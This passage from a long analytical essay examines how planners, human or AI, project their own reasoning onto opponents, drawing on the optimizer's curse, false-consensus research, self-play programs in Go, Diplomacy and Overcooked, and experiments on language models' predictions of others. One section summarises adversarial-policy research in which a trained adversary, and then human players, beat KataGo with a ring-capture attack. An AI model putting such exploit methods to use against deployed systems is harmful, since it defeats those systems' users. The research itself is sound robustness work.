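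When the errors are random, better testing reduces the overstatement. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256.

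A simulator's blind spot is systematic, so a larger test won't remove it. Suppose the rival has five possible countermoves and makes each with probability 0.20. The planner has five plans, each worth 10 unless the rival makes one particular countermove, in which case it is worth −50. Each plan fails against a different countermove, so all five average −2. The simulator gives one countermove a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four. In simulation, the plan that fails against the underestimated countermove averages 9.94, while the other four average about −5. A planner choosing at random would pick that plan one time in five, but a planner who relies on the simulation will pick it almost every time, because the simulator rarely produces the countermove that defeats it.

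Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove a similar result for statistical models. In one of their examples, the outcome improves steadily as the decision-maker increases a treatment, then falls to zero just before the maximum treatment. A straight line fits nearly all the data, so it is very accurate by the usual tests. But it implies that the maximum treatment is best, when the true outcome there is zero. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't help, because that line is the same and leads to the same choice. Two instances of one language model may have the same problem, since running them separately doesn't give them separate assumptions.

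They also simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit. It estimated gains of about 60%, within the range of 22 to 75% reported in studies of real refugee data. The gains in those studies may still be real, and one of the research groups has since supported its own with estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. But the usual method would have estimated large gains even if there were none.

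Researchers commonly use the same model to choose a decision and to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from a decade of the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of an optimised decision from data, and 35 of them used exactly the same model for both steps.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the optimizer's curse with Bayesian methods, which in effect reduce high scores according to how uncertain they are. This is good advice for random error, but halving the scores of plans A and B would still leave A ahead. Bastani and colleagues prefer to evaluate decisions using real outcomes from a randomised trial. That is impractical here because it would mean sending convoys past a hostile navy at random.

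The planning model's prior may also filter plans before the first simulated run. If the model assigns gunboats a very low probability, it will tend to propose plans that would work well without them. This selection affects even a user who asks for a single plan and tests only that one.

### When it is reasonable to project

Psychologists have argued since 1977 about whether people should ever use themselves as a guide to others. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated that 67% would refuse. Both groups thought they were in the majority, and they couldn't both be right. The researchers called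 this a false consensus and treated it as a bias.

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) describes Robyn Dawes's objection that the students might have been reasoning correctly. A student who knows nothing about how others will respond still has their own response as evidence. If every possible share of agreement seems equally likely beforehand, and k out of n observed people agree, the best estimate of the share is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With only their own response to go on (n = 1), a student who agrees should estimate 2/3, and one who refuses should estimate 1/3. The Stanford students' average estimates of agreement were close to these figures, at 62% and 33%.

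Hoch also pointed out that assuming others are like oneself is usually a good guide to which opinions are common, because most people are in the majority on most questions. Krueger and Clement give an example with four actors, two liked by 70% of the public and two by 30%. If tastes are independent, 65% of people mostly agree with the majority about the actors, and only 8% mostly disagree with it.

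Krueger and Clement accept that some projection is sound, but their experiments suggest that people do too much of it. In one, students answered a question and learned how a randomly chosen person had answered it. The two answers should have counted about equally as evidence, but the students' own answers shifted their estimates by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10. In another experiment, students heard about 20 people who had all agreed to wear the board. By Dawes's formula, a student's own choice should then have changed the estimate by only about 4 points, from 91% to 96%, but the bias persisted. Warning students about it and showing them the correct figures as they went along didn't remove it either.

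Dawes's argument is a good defence of Heuer's view that mirror-imaging may be all an analyst has, but it assumes that the person guessing is typical of the group being judged. That is reasonable when a Stanford student guesses about other Stanford students, but not when a planner, human or not, guesses about a rival president. People may partly allow for this, since Krueger and Clement mention earlier work that found no excess projection when people judged groups they didn't belong to. However, *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that people project more when a question leaves more room for interpretation, as questions about a rival's intentions usually do.

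The formula also shows why repeated simulation is misleading. Suppose a planner knows nothing about the rival and would let the ships pass in the rival's place. Treating this as one observation, the planner should put the chance that the rival lets them pass at 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for gunboats and makes plan B the better choice. The planner then simulates the rival 100 times, and the simulated rival lets the ships pass every time. If the planner counts these runs as 100 observations, the formula gives 101/102, or about 99%, and plan A looks better. But running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than like asking 100 people. A 1/3 chance of gunboats is probably too high, since a real planner would know something about how often such clashes happen, but the counting error would be the same.

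Projection is also less dangerous when evidence soon replaces it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer about players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs about each other. The players' predictions eventually become accurate if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means roughly that they haven't ruled out anything the other player will do. Kang proves that, under this and other conditions, language-model agents can approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. A planner who initially gives gunboats a probability of 0.001 can therefore learn from a real rival, but a planner who has never thought of gunboats has no probability to update.

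*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of learning to repeated negotiations. The planning agent proposes several moves, tests each against a language model that imitates the opponent based on its behaviour in earlier rounds, and makes the move with the best simulated result. When the imitating model is unsure, it is instructed to predict a response that favours the planner. This encourages the planner to experiment, and if the real opponent responds badly, the next imitation can take that into account. The method improved results over repeated rounds. The same optimism could be disastrous in a military crisis, where the planner may not get another round to correct a mistake.

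### Plans that are safe against any opponent

In some games, a planner doesn't need to predict the opponent. Suppose the convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and the rival has enough gunboats to guard only one. The planner wants only to get the ships through, and the rival wants only to stop them. If the planner tosses a coin to choose the route, the ships get through half the time, whatever the rival does. Reading the plan doesn't help the rival, as long as the planner tosses the coin afterwards.

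This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of moves has a value v and a plan that guarantees the planner at least v on average. The plan may be random, choosing each option a with probability x(a). The guaranteed value is

v = max over x of [min over m of Σ x(a) × u(a, m)].

The planner finds the worst result an opponent could cause for each possible plan, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. Game theorists call this a minimax plan. Neither q(m) nor t(m) appears in the formula, so a wrong idea of the opponent does no harm. This is the best argument for letting a system prepare against copies of itself, as Go programs have done with great success. If such programs find a minimax plan, it doesn't matter that the real opponent thinks differently.

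The coin toss is safe, but a planner who relies on it can't exploit a predictable rival. If the rival always guards the northern route, a planner who knew this could get every convoy through by going south, while the coin toss still gets only half through.

The defence is much weaker in general-sum games, where both sides can gain or lose together. Most real conflicts are of this kind, since neither side wants an accidental war over a convoy. A planner can still prepare for the worst opponent, but that may be one who would accept ruin to do harm. Liu and colleagues study sales in which a buyer and a seller both get nothing if they fail to agree. The worst buyer for the seller is one who refuses every offer. Every price earns the seller nothing from that buyer, so preparing for such a buyer doesn't help the seller choose a price. Liu and colleagues also prove that no single strategy in their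 negotiation games is the best reply to every opponent.

Training against copies has a further problem in such games. Two copies may settle on a convention that works well between them but fails with players who don't share it, just as a habit of driving on the left is dangerous in a country where people drive on the right. Programs that have only played themselves face this problem in the board game Diplomacy, where players need allies as well as victories.

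A minimax plan is also safe only against the moves included in the game. If gunboats are on the list, a cautious planner chooses plan B, because its worst result is 4 and plan A's is −50. If they are missing, plan A's worst result appears to be 10, and the planner chooses it with complete confidence. A complete list therefore matters more to this planner than to the one who compared averages. If the list comes from 100 simulated runs, gunboats will be missing from it about 90% of the time, but a single appearance is enough to change the plan. However, a long list will also include moves no real rival would make, and a planner who prepares for all of them may never send anything. Kent objected in much the same way to estimates that simply listed the worst an opponent might do.

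Finally, the guarantee holds only for the exact solution, and most interesting games are too large to solve exactly. An approximate plan guarantees only v minus some error, and its results against familiar opponents are a poor guide to the size of that error. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives an example from a hide-and-seek game between language models and other players. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, one model scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against a simple scripted opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the same model scored −8.6 and −17.5. There were only 20 matches in each role, but the difference is large. Measuring the error requires a search for an opponent that can beat the plan, and a search that uses the planner's own model may miss the same moves the planner missed.

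## Game-playing programs trained against themselves

Some programs have reached superhuman strength at board games by playing only against themselves. They offer the cleanest available test of what a planner loses by practising against a copy, because the rules are fixed, every game has a result, and an experimenter can change only the opponent and play another thousand games. The best-known results date from 2019 to 2024, so the programs are old by AI standards, but researchers have since found related problems in language models.

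### How a program learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to enclose territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, uses a neural network that mainly outputs two things for any position: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. KataGo plays both sides of a whole game this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the moves the search selected and its win estimates are closer to the games' results. The improved network plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

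KataGo mirror-images by design, because its search uses KataGo's own move probabilities to predict how the opponent will reply. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this makes sense during self-play training, when the opponent really is the same program.

To find out what happens with other players, researchers train several programs separately and pair each with all the others. Let J(i, j) be the average score when programs i and j play together. With n programs,

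self-play score = (1/n) × Σ J(i, i),

cross-play score = (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σ J(i, j),

where the second sum covers all pairs of different programs, counted in both orders. As *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains, a small gap between the two scores means that the programs work as well with strangers as with familiar partners. A large gap means that they rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training. This measure suits games in which the players share a score. In a competitive game like Go, researchers instead train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

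### Go: losing to a weak player

Ideal self-play would lead to a minimax plan, which no opponent can beat on average, but KataGo only approximates one. To find out how bad the approximation could be, Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had an accurate model of its opponent, while KataGo had only a model of itself with which to predict the adversary.

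The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and the researchers blocked this with a simple rule. They then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

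Yet the adversary is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it. Anyone who ranked possible opponents by general strength would have put it near the bottom and seen little reason to prepare for it.

People could also repeat the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Other players used it against several other leading Go programs. Finding the weakness required unlimited access to KataGo's network and about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but people could exploit it without either.

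Self-play did not expose the weakness because KataGo's games against itself rarely produced such rings. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that rings appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of those games, too rarely for the network to learn to evaluate them. When KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions with rings, the network's evaluations began to change within two months.

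KataGo's failure was narrower than the ones over Cuba or India. It modelled its opponent's goal correctly, because both sides were playing to win, though it mispredicted which positions its opponent would steer towards. Its training had also taught it little about evaluating those positions. More search helped somewhat, but it relied on the same network's estimates.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

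The ring positions added to KataGo's training soon protected it from the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against one version from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

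| Program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
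| KataGo after nine rounds | Final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

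The repairs made attacks require more resources, and some attacks stopped working when KataGo searched further. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that people also find the repaired program harder to attack when it searches more. But each defence worked much better against familiar attacks than against new ones. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings can vary in a huge number of ways, and that an adversary has little reason to look for a second kind once one works.

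Since the new type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may not explore much. This is a reasonable guess, but they reached it by elimination and did not train a Go program by another method to see whether the weakness went away.

### Diplomacy: good moves among the wrong players

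Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players usually need such help to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must guess from each other's moves who will cooperate and how.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it, a result similar to the one in Go.

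In the seven-player game, equally good players average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. A single SearchBot playing six copies of DORA scored only 1.1%. Anyone who tested both programs only against copies of DORA would conclude that SearchBot's style of play was nearly worthless, even though it did slightly better than DORA's against copies of SearchBot.

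Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to conventions. A support order only works if it exactly matches the order it supports, so two allies with several good ways to attack a neighbour must both expect the same one. DORA seems to have settled on conventions that other players don't share, including separately trained versions of DORA. When the researchers trained it twice from different random starting points, a single copy from one run scored only 7.5% against six copies from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped.

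### Keeping the program close to human play

The repair starts with a second model, trained on records of human games to predict what a person would do. Researchers call its move probabilities the anchor policy, τ. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which rewards a player for scoring well but penalises it for straying from the anchor. The player chooses its own move probabilities, π, to maximise

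U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the average score, given what the others do, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum covers all moves a. It is zero when π and τ are the same, and grows when the player often makes moves that people rarely make. The best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's average value.

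Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth one point more. With λ = 10, the player chooses B about 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ = 1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, it nearly always chooses B.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this method into the self-play of a new program, Diplodocus. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, so some stay close to human habits and others play more for points. It chooses its own moves with a very small λ, which leaves it free to play better than people do. It therefore doesn't model the others as playing the way it would in their place.

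The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in games with a mix of other programs, and then in a tournament where each game had one program and six people. They compared them with DNVI, which started from human play and then trained by self-play without the penalty, and BRBot, which learned to play well against imitations of people, among others.

| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
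|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point | 15% | Not in the tournament |
| BRBot | To imitate its opponents | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | As an anchor throughout | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | As an anchor throughout | 29% | 26% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA 32nd, among the 43 participants who had played at least five games, on a rating that also accounted for the strength of opponents. Each program played only 50 games against people, and the scores have a standard error of 3 or 4 points. The tournament therefore shows that Diplodocus was much better than DORA, but not that it was better than BRBot or the best human players.

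DNVI first learned from people, but its play moved away from human play as self-play continued, and it did not stay compatible with them. This result matters for language models because they also start from human material.

Cicero, a later program from Meta, added conversation. It used a language model to write messages and piKL to predict the other players' moves, based partly on what they had said. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that in 40 online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. This shows that an anchored program can negotiate successfully with people, but Cicero had too many other parts for us to infer from its score how much the anchor contributed.

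### Overcooked: expecting too much of a partner

A mistaken assumption about other people can be harmless in a competitive game but harmful in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent scores 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a program that plans for a perfect partner scores 8 points if the partner plays perfectly and 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

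They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup, which earns both of them 20 points. In one situation, a person stands near a finished soup, and the program stands near a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the program serves the soup. But the person will probably pick up a plate to serve the soup. A program that plans for a perfect partner will go for a plate too, so nobody fetches the onion.

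For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They used half the recordings to train a model of a human player, then trained one program to cook alongside that model. Other programs trained only with partners like themselves. The researchers then paired each program with a second model of a human player, trained on the other half of the recordings.

The self-play programs scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in cooked more slowly than a copy. To see how well any partner could do with the stand-in, the researchers trained another program directly with it. The self-play programs scored well below that program, while the program trained with the human model came closer. With real people, the program trained with the human model again did better than the self-play programs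 in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and only sometimes statistically significant.

A rough model of people was enough for a program that learned by practice. A program that calculated its moves in advance did well with an exact model of its partner but got stuck when the model was slightly wrong. A planner who replaces mirror-imaging with a poor model of the rival, and then trusts that model completely, could have the same trouble.

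Later work on Overcooked shows that partners can differ in what they want as well as how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a set of training partners that all make onion soup, because it earns points fastest. A program trained with them spoils the plans of a person who would rather cook tomatoes.

More recently, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchens and the partners in training. With 73 human players, the resulting program scored higher than the earlier ones they compared it with. In a separate foraging game, self-play programs trained with varied surroundings alone still formed private conventions. With unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar places, they scored about half as much as the program that had also trained with varied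 partners.

### What carries over to language models

The programs failed in different ways in the three games. KataGo had never learned to judge positions that its copies didn't create. DORA had expectations about cooperation that other players didn't share, and the Overcooked programs expected their partners to play as well as they did. A simulated adversary could have any of these faults. Suppose the rival president sends gunboats out of harbour as a warning and expects the convoy to slow down. If one model plays both sides, it may treat the move as a bluff in both roles, and the simulation will then show that sailing on is safe.

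Language models have an important advantage over DORA because they learn from human writing and so start with many human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in a game where players must work out what a hint means. Language models that chose their moves directly did about as well as people and used the same strategies.

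But when human conventions don't determine the choice, the models invent their own. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. The first player can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the second see the animal, or signal with a light without losing points. A correct guess gains the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If they haven't agreed what the light means, they should remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took the light's "natural" meaning to be a dog.

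GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself, removing the wall only about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. It relied on a shared understanding with its copy that didn't exist. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

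Copies of a language model can sometimes anticipate each other, though. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players were running the same model and did not let them communicate. Some beat the usual game-theoretic baseline in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in team games with four or more players. The two-player result is more worrying for a planner, because a model that predicts its copy well may seem able to predict a rival when it can only predict itself. However, both studies tested coordination, and neither asked a model to play an enemy.

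Cicero's method of anchoring self-play to human Diplomacy games would be hard to apply to a real adversary. Its developers had records of 125,261 games, played by the same kind of people it would face. Nobody has records of thousands of crises involving one president, and general human writing would anchor a model only to how people behave in general. Even a good anchor has a limit, because the piKL formula gives no probability to a move that the anchor rules out, however valuable the move is. American analysts in 1962 had something like an anchor in past Soviet practice, which suggested that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba.

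## Experiments on whether language models project themselves onto opponents

A language model guessing what another party wants or believes rarely has enough evidence to be sure. It can fill the gaps with general knowledge about people and states, or it can project its own goals and habits onto the other party. To tell the two apart, researchers use games in which they already know the right answer.

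### Changing the reader's own interests

The most direct test is the negotiation study by Li and colleagues, in which a reader model judged a negotiator's priorities from a fixed transcript while the reader's own points table changed. The 40 scenarios concerned job offers and supplier contracts. The two sides always had different top priorities but wanted the same outcome on one issue. Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped seats, and in half the games they were allowed to misrepresent their priorities.

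The researchers then asked the reader 2,880 questions about the transcripts, nine for each side of each negotiation. In the main test, the prompt described the reader as an outsider with its own points table. Giving a new table to one of the original negotiators would have made that negotiator's past moves look odd, and the reader might have reacted to that.

| What the reader saw | How often it named the partner's top priority |
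|---|---|
| Negotiator's role, original table | 51.2% |
| Outsider's role, original table (control) | 53.8% |
| Outsider's role, table matching the partner's | 66.6% |
| Outsider's role, table opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages rewritten to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages rewritten to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

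Random guessing would have given 20%. The gap between the matching and opposed tables was 15 points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1). It stayed between 13.8 and 17.5 points regardless of which family wrote the transcript and which seat it took.

A matching table raised accuracy by 12.8 points over the control, while an opposed one lowered it by only 2.2. The drop was probably small because the control table was already misleading, as the two negotiators never had the same top priority. A reader that doesn't project might therefore do better than 53.8%.

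Tone had about a third as much effect as the reader's own table, and the seniority label had no effect on accuracy, so the reader wasn't equally swayed by every irrelevant detail. But a points table is much more closely related to the question than tone is. The reader had to estimate how the partner weighted the issues, and the only such weights in its prompt were its own. It may have used those numbers because they were there, without assuming that the partner was like itself. Giving the reader an unrelated third party's table would have tested this, but the study has no such control. A planner would make the same mistake either way, but if the model is only copying, the mistake should disappear when the table is removed from the prompt, whereas a habit learned in training would remain.

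The reader model, in a negotiator's role, also had to say what the partner believed that negotiator's top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation better than they follow the other side's real interests. But the same reader model had also supplied the partner's belief, so the 72.5% partly measures how often the model agrees with itself.

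The negotiations looked competent in the transcripts, so a planner reading them would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The models reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but the average deal wasted 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed the best outcome on the issue where their interests coincided, about as often as if they had picked at random among the deals acceptable to both.

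Li and colleagues do not name the two model families or the reader, and they say the obvious next step is to test a second reader. They also relied on what the reader said about the partner, which may differ from how the reader would have acted with the partner.

They also draw a warning from the matching tables, where the reader and its partner had the same interests. The reader seemed to understand the partner better there, without doing any more inference. When a planning model's own copy plays the opponent, their shared habits from training might likewise make the model seem to understand its opponent better than it does.

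### People, other AIs and "AI models like you"

A model that assumed everybody reasons as it does would play the same way against everybody. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested whether models do this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A low guess suggests that the player expects the others to reason through many steps. Most people guess between about 22 and 33.

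Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the game 50 times under each of three prompts, which described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against people. These 21 typically guessed 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI.

Models such as o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason all the way to 0 but didn't expect people to do so, which is good evidence against the simplest form of mirror-imaging. Their guesses for people were also sensible, because if the human average is between 22 and 33, the winning number is between 15 and 22.

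However, researchers have run this game with people for three decades, so the models' training text probably describes how people play it, and the models may have relied on those descriptions. Kim also didn't score the guesses against real opponents, so the experiment shows that the models treat people differently, but not how accurately they predict people's play.

The seven models that failed the test were all older or smaller. Among them, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33, and GPT-4.1 nano 0, regardless of who their opponents were.

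Twelve of the 21 models that passed typically guessed 0 against other AIs, which may have been mirror-imaging. If all 28 models had played one another, each making its typical guess against "other AI models", the average guess would have been about 7.8 and the winning target about 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and the models that guessed 0 would have lost because they expected the others to reason as far as they did. They could not have known that the field included GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a planner seldom has full information about a rival either.

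Kim gives more weight to the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", and concludes that models rank themselves as the most rational players. The difference is small. The typical guess didn't change for 13 of the 21 models, and the average fell by just over one point. A player might also guess lower against its copies because it can be more certain that they will reason as it does, even if it doesn't think it is more rational than other players.

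The phrase "like you" may give a model little information. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted it better than its own did. The models seem to describe themselves by applying a general theory of how AIs behave.

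Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested four models in a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much they cooperated. An operator who uses one model for both sides should probably not mention this in the prompts.

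Researchers also disagree about whether a model is especially good at predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. More recently, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models do not consistently explain their own behaviour better than other models explain it, and that general ability matters at least as much as whether a model is explaining itself. If Song and colleagues are right, a planning model will predict a copy of itself more easily than a real rival, and may predict a closely related model almost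 as easily.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Earlier models did worse at predicting people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on a large set of human choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The study first appeared in June 2024, and its models are long superseded.

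A gamble's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. People often choose the gamble with the lower expected value, and their choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with a rule of always choosing the higher one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule. When the prompt was about what "you" would choose, the correlation was 0.90. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would choose much as it did, which looks like projection.

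But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, the choices it predicted were less rational and closer to those people actually make. So the model could predict imperfect choices, but it didn't predict them for people.

Another of their experiments suggests where that expectation came from. Models saw which of several sets of objects a person had chosen and had to infer the person's preferences. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. GPT-4o may have learned this assumption from human writing and applied it both to people and to itself. If so, replacing the simulated adversary with a human officer might not remove the error, because the officer may share the assumption, as did the American analysts who thought Sadat would not start a war he couldn't win.

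Kim's later models predicted that people would reason through only a step or two. This may not be progress, because choosing between gambles and guessing an average are different tasks, and the guessing game is unusually well documented.

Newer models still play differently from people, so projecting their own play onto people would mislead them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to each player's behavior in a repeated game. The programs that best described people kept track of how often the opponent had made each move. Those for Gemini 2.5 also took account of the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 was more detailed still. If GPT-5.1 assumed that human opponents tracked its moves as closely as it tracked theirs, it would overestimate most people. The study didn't measure what the models expected of people,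 so it doesn't show that they make this assumption.

### Inferring an opponent's beliefs and using them

A planner can also misjudge a rival by failing to work out what the rival believes. Suppose the president expects the convoy to turn back at the first warning shot. That belief would explain why the gunboats came out, but the planner has to infer it from what the president has done so far.

*Beyond Successful Play* separates the ability to infer an opponent's beliefs from the ability to use them. In its hide-and-seek game, both players choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker wins the round if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The main opponents are algorithms that learn from the other player's moves, and the more advanced ones also model how the other player learns. The researchers can therefore look up the opponent's exact expectations and the probability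 of its next move at each point.

In one test, GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions based on the histories of six recorded matches. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when the prompt supplied the opponent's true belief. It chose worse when given beliefs from other matches than when given the true ones, so it was using the information and not just responding to an extra line in the prompt. However, using the information is easy in this game, because a hider who knows where the seeker expects to find them only has to choose the other place.

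GPT-5.4 had much more trouble inferring the opponent's belief. In a separate test with 24 matches, its estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for answering "50%" every time. Asking it to state the belief before forecasting the opponent's move didn't clearly improve the forecast.

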